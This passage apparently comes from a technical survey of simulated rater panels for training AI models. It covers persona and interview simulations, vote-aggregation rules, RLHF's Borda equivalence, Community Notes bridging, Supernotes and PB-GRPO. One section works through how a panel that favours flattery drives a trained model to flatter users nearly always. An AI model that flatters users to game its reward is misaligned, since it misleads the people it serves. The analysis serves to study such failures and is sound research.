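A simulated rater can be built from an interview, which reveals more about a person's life than preference comparisons do. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. The interviewer followed a script written by sociologists, with topics ranging from people's life stories to their views on policing, and asked its own follow-up questions. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words. To simulate a participant, the researchers put the whole transcript into a language model's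 prompt and told the model to answer as that person.

Participants also answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American study of attitudes and behaviour, and answered them again two weeks later. The simulations matched 69% of the original answers, and the participants' second answers matched 81%. The often-quoted accuracy of 85% is 69% divided by 81%.

In a 2026 revision of the study, Park and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5 and compared several kinds of information.

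| Basis for the prediction | Survey answers matched |
|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The participant, two weeks later | 79.5% |

In the 2024 version, interviews clearly worked better than survey answers. The tie in the revision may be due to the newer model or to a change in the test. The earlier test hid a participant's answers to all questions in the same category as the one being predicted. The revised test hid only the answers being predicted, so the model could see answers to closely related questions.

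A two-hour interview is probably longer than necessary. Removing a random 80% of each transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary lowered it only to 68.7%, so the facts matter much more than the person's way of speaking.

The revision also shows that a demographic prompt produces little individuality. In a check on 200 participants, the demographic simulation agreed with the real person 61% of the time and with a simulation given no information about the person 75% of the time. When given interviews and survey answers, the simulation agreed with the real person 73% of the time and with the no-information simulation 64%.

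Richer information did not improve predictions of behaviour. Participants played five games with real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error in predicting their choices was 0.27 for simulations based on demographics, 0.29 for those based on interviews and surveys, and 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express without showing how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. They did not test judgements of chatbot answers, so we don't know whether choosing an answer is more like filling in a survey or playing one of these games.

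Participants received $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and games. *InterviewSim* (2026) avoids the cost of new interviews by using archived ones in the public domain. People with public interviews are probably better known than average, so such an archive would be a poor basis for a representative panel.

### What each kind of rater can capture

A persona prompt can be used to simulate people who have never rated anything, including fictional people. The model fills in what the description leaves out from its general associations, and two people with the same description get the same predictions. Nobody can check whether predictions about a fictional person are right.

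A fitted rater model can pick up tastes that people would struggle to put into words. Participants in PRISM wrote instructions for how they wanted a chatbot to behave. When Shenfeld and colleagues gave a model those instructions, its answers beat unpersonalised ones 61.9% of the time, while their own method reached 76.7% after five comparisons. But language models supplied some of the preferences and judged the answers, so this evidence is only suggestive.

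The shared functions also limit what a fitted model can learn about someone new. Suppose Chloe mostly cares whether an answer cites its sources, but the functions cover only detail and plain language. Fitting will still give her weights, which may look reasonable if detailed answers happen to cite more sources. More comparisons from Chloe won't fix this while the functions stay frozen. The developer would have to learn new functions from raters who include people like her.

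An interview can reveal things that no existing function measures, and a language model can apply them to topics on which the person has never compared answers. For example, a participant who mentions being a student probably has no workplace supervisor. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews directly answer about one in ten survey questions and give some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. They warn that an interview about fashion would do little to help predict someone's views on exercise.

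Developers can combine these sources, and the better results from using interviews and surveys together suggest that they should when their budget allows. But the methods differ enormously in how much computation they need during training. In the earlier example of a training run with 80,000 answers and 100 raters, an interview-based panel makes eight million judgements, each with a transcript of about 6,500 words in the prompt. Storing the processed transcripts would avoid much of the repeated work, but the panel would still have to make all eight million judgements. LoRe computes the shared functions once per answer, then weights their outputs differently for each rater to get all 100 scores.

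## How the panel's votes become one reward

The aggregation rule determines how much each simulated rater's judgement counts, and therefore which raters the model learns to satisfy. The evidence on these rules comes mainly from voting theory, simulations and reward models trained on human comparisons, with little from training on a simulated panel.

### Ten raters and three answers

Suppose a panel has six raters in group A and four in group B. Each rater in group A scores answers X, Y and Z at 9, 7 and 5 out of 10, and each rater in group B scores them at 2, 6 and 10. If all these predicted scores are accurate, the winning answer depends only on the rule for combining them.

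| Rule | What it computes for each answer | X | Y | Z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average score | 6.2 | 6.6 | 7.0 | Z |
| Majority | Number of first choices | 6 | 0 | 4 | X |
| Borda count | Rivals beaten, added up over all raters | 12 | 10 | 8 | X |
| Copeland | Rivals beaten in a majority vote | 2 | 1 | 0 | X |
| Instant-runoff | First choices after eliminating the weakest answer | 6 | out | 4 | X |
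| Worst group | Lower of the two group averages | 2 | 6 | 5 | Y |

### Using the scores

If $s_i(y)$ is rater i's score for answer y, the mean over n raters is

$$R_{\text{mean}}(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(y)$$

The argument for the mean is that it reflects how much people care. Moving from X to Z lowers the score from each rater in group A by four points and raises the score from each rater in group B by eight, so Z has the higher mean even though group B is smaller.

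Averaging raw scores only makes sense if a point means the same for every rater. Group B's scores run from 2 to 10, and group A's only from 5 to 9. If a developer rescales the scores so that each rater's favourite gets 1 and least favourite gets 0, the means become 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and X wins. The scores alone can't show whether group B cares more or just uses more of the scale. Fitted rater models have the same problem, because a large gap between two learned scores may only mean that the person chooses very consistently. Freedman avoids this by reducing each juror's scores to a ranking, which stays the same if all the scores double.

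The worst-group rule scores an answer by its average in the group that likes it least:

$$R_{\text{worst}}(y) = \min_{g} \bar{s}_g(y)$$

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, apply this egalitarian idea to training. They illustrate the need for it with film reviews. Most raters wanted positive text and didn't care about length, while a minority wanted short text and didn't care about tone. A model trained on a single pooled reward wrote very positive text and ignored length, although a review can be both positive and short. Chakraborty and colleagues also prove a lower limit on how badly a single reward serves a group. The limit rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the population shrinks.

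Their method sorts raters into groups by their choices, fits a reward model $r_g$ to each group, and trains the model π to maximise

$$\min_g \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r_g(y)\right] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where λ is the weight of the KL penalty and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen copy. The minimum applies to each group's average over everything the model writes, and this can change the result. Without the penalty, a model that gives answer Y five times out of six and Z the rest of the time leaves both groups with an average of 6.7. A panel that takes the minimum separately for each answer would train the model to give only Y, which leaves group B with 6.

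This rule can let a tiny group determine the reward for everyone. It is also sensitive to how harshly each group scores. If group B marked every answer two points lower, the worst-group winner would change from Y to Z, while the mean would still pick Z. Reward models fitted to comparisons make this problem worse because only the gaps between their scores are meaningful, so the developer has to choose a zero point for each group before taking the minimum.

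Taking the minimum over individual raters also selects for predictions that are too low. If 100 people would all score an answer at 7, and the predictions have independent errors with a standard deviation of one point, the lowest prediction will be about 4.5 on average.

Some rules fall between the mean and the minimum. To decide whose simulated labels to replace with human ones, Ding and colleagues add up $u^\rho/\rho$ over personas, where $u$ measures how accurately the labels represent a persona. The same formula could combine approval scores. At ρ = 1 it ranks answers as the mean does, and as ρ becomes very negative its ranking approaches that of the minimum. At ρ = 0 the logarithm of $u$ replaces $u^\rho/\rho$, which ranks answers by the product of their scores. In the ten-rater example, Z wins at ρ = 1 and narrowly at ρ = 0, but Y wins at ρ = −1.

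*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) compared several ways to combine rewards from different groups. Taking the maximum, which scores an answer by the group that likes it most, could raise average alignment while lowering it for the worst-served group. An adaptive rule gave more weight to groups the model had served badly so far. It produced better results for the worst-served group than taking the mean did, with comparable or better fairness overall.

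### Using only the rankings

Counting first choices is the simplest voting rule, and differences in how people use a scale don't affect it. But it ignores everything below first place. It would pick X even if group B considered X dangerous and group A thought all three answers were almost equally good.

Copeland's rule compares every pair of answers by majority vote and ranks the answers by their number of wins. An answer that beats every other answer always comes first. The drawback is that a 6–4 win counts as much as a 10–0 win. Developers may use this rule without knowing it. Halpern and colleagues report that many deployments reduce the labels on each pair to the majority's choice before fitting a reward model, which makes the fitted scores follow Copeland's ranking.

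Instant-runoff repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first choices and passes its votes to each rater's next choice. Its main advantage is that near-duplicates of an answer don't change the result, but it can eliminate a good compromise early. If two raters in group A moved Y just above X, Y would beat both X and Z by 6–4 and win under Copeland's rule. Instant-runoff would eliminate Y first, because only two raters put it on top, and then elect X. The rule also produces a winner instead of a score for each answer, so it is better suited to choosing among finished answers than to training.

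The Borda count uses each rater's whole ranking. An answer's Borda score is the share of comparisons it wins against its rivals. For X, that is 12 out of 20, or 60%. This method rewards answers that many people find acceptable. Halpern and colleagues mention the classic objection that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

Raters can also gain by lying. If the four raters in group B pretend to prefer Y to Z, Y gets 14 points and beats X, which they like least. A simulated rater has no motive to lie, but it learned from the choices of people who might have had one.

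### Why ordinary training behaves like a Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count. They assumed unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

The idea of the proof is simple. At the best fit, a small change to one answer's score r(y) cannot reduce the training penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives

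$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{z} \sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{z} P(y \succ z)$$

where m is the number of answers, σ is the Bradley–Terry formula that turns a score gap into a probability, and an answer counts as tying with itself. The left side is the average win rate the model predicts for y, and the right side is its actual average win rate, which gives the same ranking as the Borda count. Since the left side increases with r(y), an answer with a higher win rate must have a higher score.

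In the ten-rater example, the best-fitting scores are 0.27 for X, 0 for Y and −0.27 for Z. They predict that X beats Y 57% of the time and Z 63% of the time. The true figure is 60% in both cases, so only the average of the two predictions is right. The reward model's ranking is the reverse of the ranking by mean satisfaction. If the three answers are equally likely at the start and the KL penalty has a weight of 0.1, the mathematically optimal trained model gives X 93% of the time.

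A better algorithm could not fix this, because the comparisons record which option a rater prefers but not by how much. If group B's scores were 4, 5 and 6 instead of 2, 6 and 10, every comparison would have the same result, but X would have the highest mean, 7.0, and pooled training would have chosen well. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by mean satisfaction from comparisons like these.

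Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Training on users' comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly and hurts poorer students a lot. But they warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

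*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) concludes that developers should preserve different preferences during reward learning, because corrections after deployment do not fix the cause. Its evidence comes from controlled preference data with fixed groups.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested one way to preserve disagreement. They used Anthropic's dataset, which combines comparisons based on helpfulness with others based on harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on both preferred the harmful answer for 25% of jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving one. The researchers also trained a model to predict a range of possible scores for each answer, and judged answers by the bottom of that range. This reduced the failures to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. A simulated panel already provides a range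 of scores, so a developer could use a low percentile in the same way. A low percentile would also be less sensitive to one bad prediction than the minimum.

### How much comparisons can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much satisfaction a method can lose by learning from comparisons. Their measure, distortion, is the highest achievable average satisfaction divided by the average the method achieves, in the worst possible population. A distortion of 1 means no loss. For the ten raters, choosing X instead of Z gives a ratio of 7.0 to 6.2, or 1.13, a mild loss.

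In this model, each person scores answers between 0 and 1 and chooses with some randomness. The probability of choosing x over y is σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where u is the person's score and β measures how consistently people choose. People with weak preferences more often choose the answer they score lower, so win rates contain some information about preference strength. But that information is limited. With β = 5, a person picks the answer they score higher 92% of the time when the scores differ by 0.5 and 99% when they differ by 1.

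If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many possible answers. This is about 2.5 for β = 5. The proof constructs a population with an intense minority. For example, 20% of people give one special answer a score of 1 and all others 0. The remaining 80% give the special answer 0 and all others 0.1. With β = 5, every answer then beats every other about half the time, so the comparisons look like coin flips and can't reveal which answer is special. Yet its average score is 0.20, compared with 0.08 for the others.

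Ordinary RLHF does worse. Without a KL penalty, its distortion can be about twice this limit when β is large. When the trained model has to stay close to its starting point, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. This can happen because the reward model fits the pairs that raters compare often, which makes it less accurate on rare ones, and the KL penalty may limit the trained model to choosing between answers that were rarely compared. Gölz and colleagues don't know whether distortion can still grow exponentially when the compared answers come from the starting model.

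A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee, with or without the constraint. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats on average. If the ten raters' scores are divided by 10 and the raters choose with β = 5, Y beats X 51% of the time, Z beats Y 51% and X beats Z 54%. No answer beats both others, so Nash learning gives Y 57% of the time and X and Z about 22% each. If the raters always choose the answer they score higher, X beats both others and Nash learning gives only X.

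All these calculations assume that everyone receives the same mix of answers. Giving X to group A and Z to group B would raise the mean to 9.4. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) developed a method for systems that know which groups a user belongs to. It extends the guarantee to every group at once, even when groups overlap. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

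The limits apply when a panel supplies comparisons. A panel that predicts scores can average them directly and avoid this loss, but only if the scores are accurate and comparable between raters.

### Rewarding agreement between opposing camps

Community Notes, the system that the social network X uses to add corrections to misleading posts, has a rule designed for divided audiences. Volunteers rate a proposed note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The software models the rating of note n by rater u as

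$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here μ is the general tendency to give high ratings, and the rater intercept $i_u$ is the rater's leniency. The note intercept $i_n$ is the bridging score. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint $f_u$ by the note's slant $f_n$. The software estimates all these numbers together by matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of ratings using a few numbers for each row and column. Raters don't have to declare a political view, because the software infers their viewpoints from patterns of agreement.

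When raters praise a note that matches their viewpoint, the last term can account for the praise, and the bridging score stays low. If raters with opposite viewpoints both praise it, the last term can't account for both sides' ratings, so the bridging score has to rise. The basic rule publishes a note if its bridging score is above 0.4 and its slant is between −0.5 and 0.5.

For the ten raters, suppose that a score of 6 or more counts as helpful, that the viewpoints are +1 for group A and −1 for group B, and that μ and leniency are ignored. X and Z each get a bridging score of 0.5, and Y gets 1. With these viewpoints, X would still get 0.5 if group A had 90 raters and group B had ten, even though 90% of the panel would find it helpful. With the original scores from 0 to 10, Z beats Y by 7.5 to 6.5, because group B's high scores for Z outweigh group A's lower ones. A developer who wants answers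 that both groups accept should therefore use yes-or-no judgements or limit the slant.

*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested the real algorithm on simulated ratings, where each note's intended helpfulness was known. When 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm left only 1.3% of the helpful notes unpublished. With sparse ratings that followed the pattern on X, it usually left more than 40% unpublished, and more than 80% when raters differed greatly in leniency. When the notes were highly polarised, almost 80% of those it published were unhelpful. The dense and sparse tests differed in other ways too, so missing ratings may not explain the whole gap, but a simulated panel could avoid them by having every rater judge every answer.

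Manipulation was even more damaging. When about 12% of raters consistently marked down helpful notes, the algorithm published no helpful notes, even though these raters weren't coordinating. A coordinated group of about 20% could block every helpful note with a particular slant without affecting other notes. When honest raters were polarised or chose notes according to slant, as few as 5% could block most of the targeted notes. The algorithm removes raters who often disagree with its decisions, but this stops working once there are enough bad raters to change those decisions. In a simulated panel, a model that consistently misjudges one group's views could have a similar effect, even though no rater is deliberately sabotaging the results.

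### A jury from three centuries

Freedman's experiment shows how the voting rule and the jury's make-up can change the outcome. The simulated jurors represented people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. Each had six weights for moral concerns such as care, equality, authority and purity, drawn from distributions that Freedman set by hand for each century. The software estimated each juror's weights from 20 comparisons, and the resulting models put 86–91% of answer pairs in the right order. Juries of 30 then voted on ten answers to each of three questions. Freedman repeated every vote with 200 newly drawn juries.

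The table shows the most frequent winners for juries with ten members from each century.

| Question | First choices or instant-runoff | Borda or Copeland |
|---|---|---|
| Should women have the same rights as men? | No, heaven set man over woman | Women who served in the war have earned the vote |
| Should marriage law make the husband head of the household? | Yes, he governs it as a king governs a realm | Yes, he has earned the final word but should listen |
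| Should the state try people accused of witchcraft? | Yes, it is the magistrate's duty | The same answer |

Juries from a single century chose the same answer under all four rules in seven of nine cases, while mixed juries did so only on witchcraft. The choice of rule therefore mattered most when jurors disagreed most, which is what a diverse panel is meant to handle. The make-up of the jury mattered even more. Juries drawn only from the 21st century chose full equality for women and opposed witch trials, but no mixed jury chose any of their winning answers.

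These results don't measure what people in any century believed. Freedman points out that the single-century winners largely follow from the chosen weights, and three questions are too few to show how often the rule matters in practice.

### Near-duplicate answers

Freedman deliberately included near-duplicates among the answers. Three of the ten answers on women's rights were versions of the same religious argument against equality. Language models also tend to produce near-duplicates, so a panel will often have to compare nearly identical texts.

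Under some voting rules, adding a paraphrase of an answer can change the winner. If the ten-rater example also includes a paraphrase of Y that every rater likes slightly less than Y, then Y gains ten Borda points for beating it on every ballot. X gains six, so Y wins by 20 to 18. A paraphrase can also hurt an answer when only first choices count. If half of group A prefers a paraphrase of X, the two versions get three votes each and Z wins with four. Instant-runoff reunites those votes when it eliminates one of the versions, which is why Freedman uses it as the main rule. The experiment did not compare votes with and without the duplicates, so it doesn't show how much the duplicates mattered.

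Halpern and colleagues describe a correction for training that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others. The developer has to decide how to measure the similarity between two texts. The guarantee also assumes that people choose almost at random between near-identical answers. Simulated raters may not do so, because even a tiny difference in score puts one answer above the other on every ballot. In the example, halving the weights of Y and its paraphrase would still leave Y narrowly ahead of X.

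## How the panel's score is used to select answers and train models

A developer can use a panel's scores to pick the best of several drafts or to train the model that writes them. The panel's mistakes have more influence in training than in selection. Researchers have tested several selection systems on real people, but the one training experiment described here used only simulated people.

### Four uses, from mild to strong

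Suppose one in 100 of a model's drafts flatters the reader. Real users dislike this, but the panel scores flattering drafts above all others. How often users get flattery depends on how the developer uses the scores.

The mildest use is best-of-n selection. The model writes n drafts, the panel scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. If each draft has a 1% chance of containing flattery and the panel always prefers flattery, the user gets it 15% of the time with 16 drafts and 63% of the time with 100. The model stays the same, and no answer can become more than n times as likely as before. Developers can also correct the panel or switch to another aggregation rule without retraining anything. But every request needs n drafts and a full round of scoring.

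A developer can avoid generating and scoring many drafts for each answer by fine-tuning the model to imitate the highest-scoring drafts. The cycle can then repeat with new drafts from the updated model. If the imitation is perfect, the share of flattering drafts rises from 1% to 15% after one round of best-of-16, and to 92% after two.

Preference training on pairs also uses the losing drafts. For each prompt, the panel picks the better of two drafts, and the developer trains the model on these choices without fitting a reward model first. A widely used algorithm, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), minimises the penalty

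$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

where $y_w$ is the winner, $y_l$ is the loser, and β controls how closely the trained model π stays to the frozen copy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The penalty starts at 0.69. With β = 0.1, it has fallen only to 0.63 by the time the winner is twice as likely as before and the loser half as likely, so training keeps pushing. In 1,000 pairs, about 20 contain a flattering draft, which nearly always wins. But the panel judges only drafts written before training, so DPO can't exploit mistakes that the panel would make only on new kinds of answers.

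Reinforcement learning can amplify a panel's preference for flattery, because the model keeps writing new answers and the panel scores them at every step, often for hundreds or thousands of steps. If the original model flatters the reader in 1% of its answers, flattery adds one point to the score, and the KL penalty has a weight of 0.1, then the model that maximizes the score minus the penalty flatters the reader in 99.6% of its answers.

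*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) measured how a fixed scorer gets worse as the trained model changes. The scorer predicted how well proposals for improving language models would work, and software could check its predictions by carrying out the proposals. After 16 training steps, 18% of the proposals it encouraged were worse than the average of their group, rising to 46% after 64 steps and 55% after 128. Simulated raters predict people's tastes instead, which may be easier or harder, but they will also have to judge answers increasingly unlike those they learned from. In ordinary RLHF, developers can collect more human data during training and improve the reward model, as *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) points out, but a panel gets this correction only if someone also keeps asking real people.

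### The Habermas Machine and its forerunner

The consensus-writing system that Bakker and colleagues built in 2022 used simulated raters to pick the best of 16 drafts. The researchers also fine-tuned the system's writing model, but they chose the training drafts using ratings from human participants, keeping those that averaged at least 6 on a seven-point quality scale. They ignored agreement ratings at this stage so that the model would keep offering a range of positions for the simulated raters to choose from. In the second of two training rounds, the simulated raters picked which drafts participants saw, so they indirectly influenced the training data.

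Fine-tuning raised participants' agreement more than selection did. In a regression on their agreement ratings, fine-tuning improved on a model prompted with examples by 0.40, and selection added another 0.12. Using the welfare of the least satisfied person instead of the average made no reliable difference to the ratings. The system did respond to its audience. When it left out some members' opinions, those members agreed with the resulting statements about half a point less than the others did.

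*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) developed this system into the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Small groups in the United Kingdom again wrote opinions on political questions, but the rater model now predicted how each person would rank the drafts, and a simulated election chose one as the group statement. Members then wrote critiques of the statement, and the system repeated the process to produce a revised version.

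*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, an essay about the system, favors rankings over scores because scores may not be comparable between people and adding them up may reward those who exaggerate. The election can use the Schulze method, which, like Copeland's rule, compares every pair of drafts by majority vote. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the method in effect ignores the narrowest of the three victories. It also prevents near-duplicate drafts from splitting the vote.

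To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups and made one member of each the mediator. Mediators received training, and they earned a bonus for statements that their group liked best. The other members preferred the machine's statements 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but members still endorsed them more strongly after an adjustment for length. The mediators weren't professionals, so the result doesn't show that the machine would beat an experienced mediator.

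The simulated election gave weight to minority opinions as well as the majority's. Minority opinions made up 29% of all opinions on average, and in an analysis of the text, they had a weight of 29% in the first group statements and 36% in the revised ones. After the discussions, the gap between the shares of members for and against a position had grown by about eight percentage points, but it didn't change in groups that only read each other's opinions.

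According to the essay, tests that removed parts of the system showed that the simulated election contributed most to members' endorsement. In the 2022 system, fine-tuning the model that wrote the drafts had mattered more, so the value of selection seems to depend on how good and how varied the drafts are. The essay also reports that the small, dated rater model, trained on people's actual preferences, outperformed a much larger general model that relied on a prompt. Both the Habermas Machine and its forerunner used simulated ratings only to select among drafts, not as a training reward.

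### Supernotes

Community Notes has a shortage of notes that both sides accept. On 91% of the posts for which somebody has proposed a note, no note gets enough support to appear. De, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *Supernotes*, tried to rescue such posts by merging the proposed notes into a better one. Their system works in four steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini writes 100 drafts from different selections and orderings of the existing notes.
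2. The software draws a random jury from real Community Notes raters, predicts how each would rate every draft, and computes a bridging score.
3. Filters remove unsuitable drafts. A language model checks for biased wording, speculation and opinion, and simple rules reject broken links, links that weren't in the original notes, and text over 280 characters.
4. The remaining draft with the highest bridging score becomes the Supernote.

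The rater model is a neural network fitted to 2.1 million real ratings. Its input describes each rater with only two numbers, the leniency and viewpoint from the Community Notes algorithm. The model combines these with numerical representations of the post and the note, then outputs the probabilities of the ratings "helpful", "somewhat helpful" and "not helpful".

The model had an AUC of 0.85 on later ratings that weren't in its training data. AUC measures how often a model ranks a true case above a false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. De and colleagues also tested whether the whole jury could pick the note that real raters had scored highest on a post. It succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 36% for random guessing. Its success rate was 76% when there were two notes to choose from, but only 49% when there were more than three. Picking the best of 100 similar drafts is probably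 even harder.

The way the jury turns probabilities into votes made a large difference. Suppose the model gives each of 100 jurors a 60% chance of voting "helpful", 25% for "somewhat helpful" and 15% for "not helpful". Taking each juror's most likely vote produces 100 "helpful" votes, the same as for a note that every juror is certain to find helpful. Both notes would get a bridging score of about 0.6, so the score wouldn't distinguish them. Drawing each vote at random according to its probability produces a split of about 60, 25 and 15, which preserves the uncertainty in the jurors' predicted votes.

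In tests against real bridging scores, this sampling reduced the average error from 0.16 to 0.09, a considerable improvement when the threshold for publishing a note is 0.4. Sampling works only if the probabilities are accurate, and De and colleagues found that they were. A developer could instead give the algorithm each juror's expected rating, which is 0.725 in this example if "somewhat helpful" counts as half. That would produce the same score on average, without the randomness. Panels built from persona prompts have the same problem, because a language model's single best guess about each person also hides the uncertainty in the prediction.

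Forty-two Americans, half of them left-leaning and half right-leaning, then compared Supernotes with the best existing notes on 100 posts, without knowing which was which. They preferred the Supernote 75.2% of the time. But the test included only posts on which the simulated jury had scored the Supernote above its rival and above 0.4. When the researchers ran the participants' own ratings through the Community Notes algorithm, Supernotes averaged 0.32, below the 0.4 that the jury had predicted each would exceed, while the existing notes averaged 0.24. Possible reasons for the shortfall are that each note received only about five ratings and that the highest of 100 predicted scores is likely to be an overestimate.

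In a follow-up, 20 participants compared Supernotes with random drafts from the same system and preferred the Supernotes 61.5% of the time. The filters rejected few drafts, so most of this advantage probably came from the jury. If the two experiments are comparable, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that a random draft would have beaten the best existing note about 65% of the time, so merging the notes seems to have helped slightly more than selecting among the drafts. De and colleagues used the jury's scores to select drafts and to choose the prompt, but not to train GPT-4o-mini.

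### Training on community feedback

Several of the same researchers soon proposed using such a jury for training. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) call this reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how different kinds of users would rate a note, and the note-writing model's reward would be the expected bridging score. Human raters would still decide which notes appear. The paper doesn't test the method.

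Li and colleagues expect problems from rewarding a model only for its bridging score. The model might settle on a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style, so they suggest also rewarding notes with a new style or framing. They also warn that it might learn to write persuasive but inaccurate notes, and that more capable models could assemble convincing evidence for almost any claim. Too many notes could overwhelm the volunteers who are supposed to catch such errors.

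X has since adopted at least part of the idea. In February 2026, it began an experiment in which AI writes the first draft of a note and contributors give feedback. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026) reports that X's Keith Coleman described this as a way for models to learn continuously from the community.

*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, September 2026) describes a much larger system, the Community Writer. It researches posts and proposes notes using two models, the standard Grok 4.20 and a custom version called CN Grok. The developers trained CN Grok further on Community Notes data, including what people had found helpful, to improve its research, judgement and presentation. The paper doesn't specify the training algorithm or whether simulated raters supplied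 a reward.

The paper gives much more detail on how the system selects notes. Each model writes up to three drafts, and a small classifier trained on past ratings picks the best. Another custom Grok model predicts whether raters will find the note helpful and can reject it. A further check compares the draft with 100 recent notes that succeeded and 100 that failed. These models predict the crowd's verdict directly rather than simulating a panel of raters. After submission, another model uses the first few real ratings, grouped by the raters' viewpoints, to withdraw notes that seem likely to fail.

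In four weeks of June 2026, the system drafted about 240,000 notes and submitted about 40,000. Human raters approved about 3,600 of those submitted, which made up 52% of all the notes that X displayed as helpful. The share was 55% by September, according to DiResta (2026) in *Briefing*. Much of this share is due to volume, since only about 9% of the system's notes earned a helpful rating, roughly the same as for other leading AI writers and less than for some of the most prolific human ones. Miller and colleagues report results only for the whole system, so the effect of CN Grok's special training is unknown.

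Selecting for predicted approval also affects which subjects get notes. Before any writing starts, another model discards posts that are unlikely to get a helpful note, including 83% of those in the largest feed. Some false claims never get an approved correction, such as the claims of rigged ballot counting in the Los Angeles mayoral election described in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026). People and AI systems both proposed corrections, but none won enough agreement among raters to appear. A system trained on such outcomes could learn to skip posts like these.

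### Training on simulated satisfaction

*PB-GRPO* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest example of simulated ratings used as a training reward. The team trained a small Qwen model to infer what users want from a conversation when they don't say. The 128 training personas cover 32 hidden preferences, with four personas for each. One persona is a 20-year-old design student whose father keeps comparing her with a successful cousin. She wants somebody to listen, and withdraws if the model offers advice.

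Claude Sonnet 4 plays the user for up to eight rounds. The model being trained receives the persona's description but not the hidden preference. Claude Sonnet 4 then acts as a judge with access to the preference and scores the whole conversation from 0 to 1. This score is the reward.

After comparing each score with the group's average, ordinary GRPO divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. With only a few conversations per group, that standard deviation is unreliable. PB-GRPO, short for preference-batched GRPO, estimates it from all the personas with the same hidden preference:

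$$A_{q,i} = \frac{r_{q,i} - \mu_q}{\sigma_k + \epsilon}$$

Here $r_{q,i}$ is the score of conversation i with persona q, and $\mu_q$ is the average score for that persona and opening message. $\sigma_k$ is the pooled standard deviation for hidden preference k, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. $A_{q,i}$ determines how strongly training encourages or discourages what the model did in that conversation.

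Suppose four conversations score 0.50, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.50. Ordinary GRPO gives the one that scored 0.51 a value of 1.41, which strongly reinforces it even though the difference could easily be noise in the judge's scores. If the pooled standard deviation is 0.10, PB-GRPO gives it a value of only 0.1.

Wang and colleagues tested the trained models on 100 new personas and counted a conversation as successful if its score exceeded 0.70.

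| Method | Personas used to estimate the standard deviation | Successful conversations |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE++ | All personas in the batch | 38.5% |
| Ordinary GRPO | One persona at a time | 54.6% |
| PB-GRPO | Personas with the same hidden preference | 63.8% |

The same Claude model expanded the persona descriptions, played the users and judged the conversations in both training and testing. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that no human checked the satisfaction scores. The results show that the training carries over to new personas under the same judge, but real users might not notice any improvement.

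PB-GRPO trained the model on simulated satisfaction scores, applying each persona's score only to its own conversation. No panel voted on a shared answer, unlike in Zheng and colleagues' travel planner, where one plan has to suit everyone. All the personas' scores still train a single model, and the standard deviation used to rescale them affects how much influence each persona has. Ordinary GRPO rescales every persona's scores to the same spread, so a persona that barely distinguishes between good and bad conversations counts as much as one that reacts strongly. PB-GRPO gives more influence to stronger reactions among personas with the same preferences.

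## How closely simulated raters match real groups

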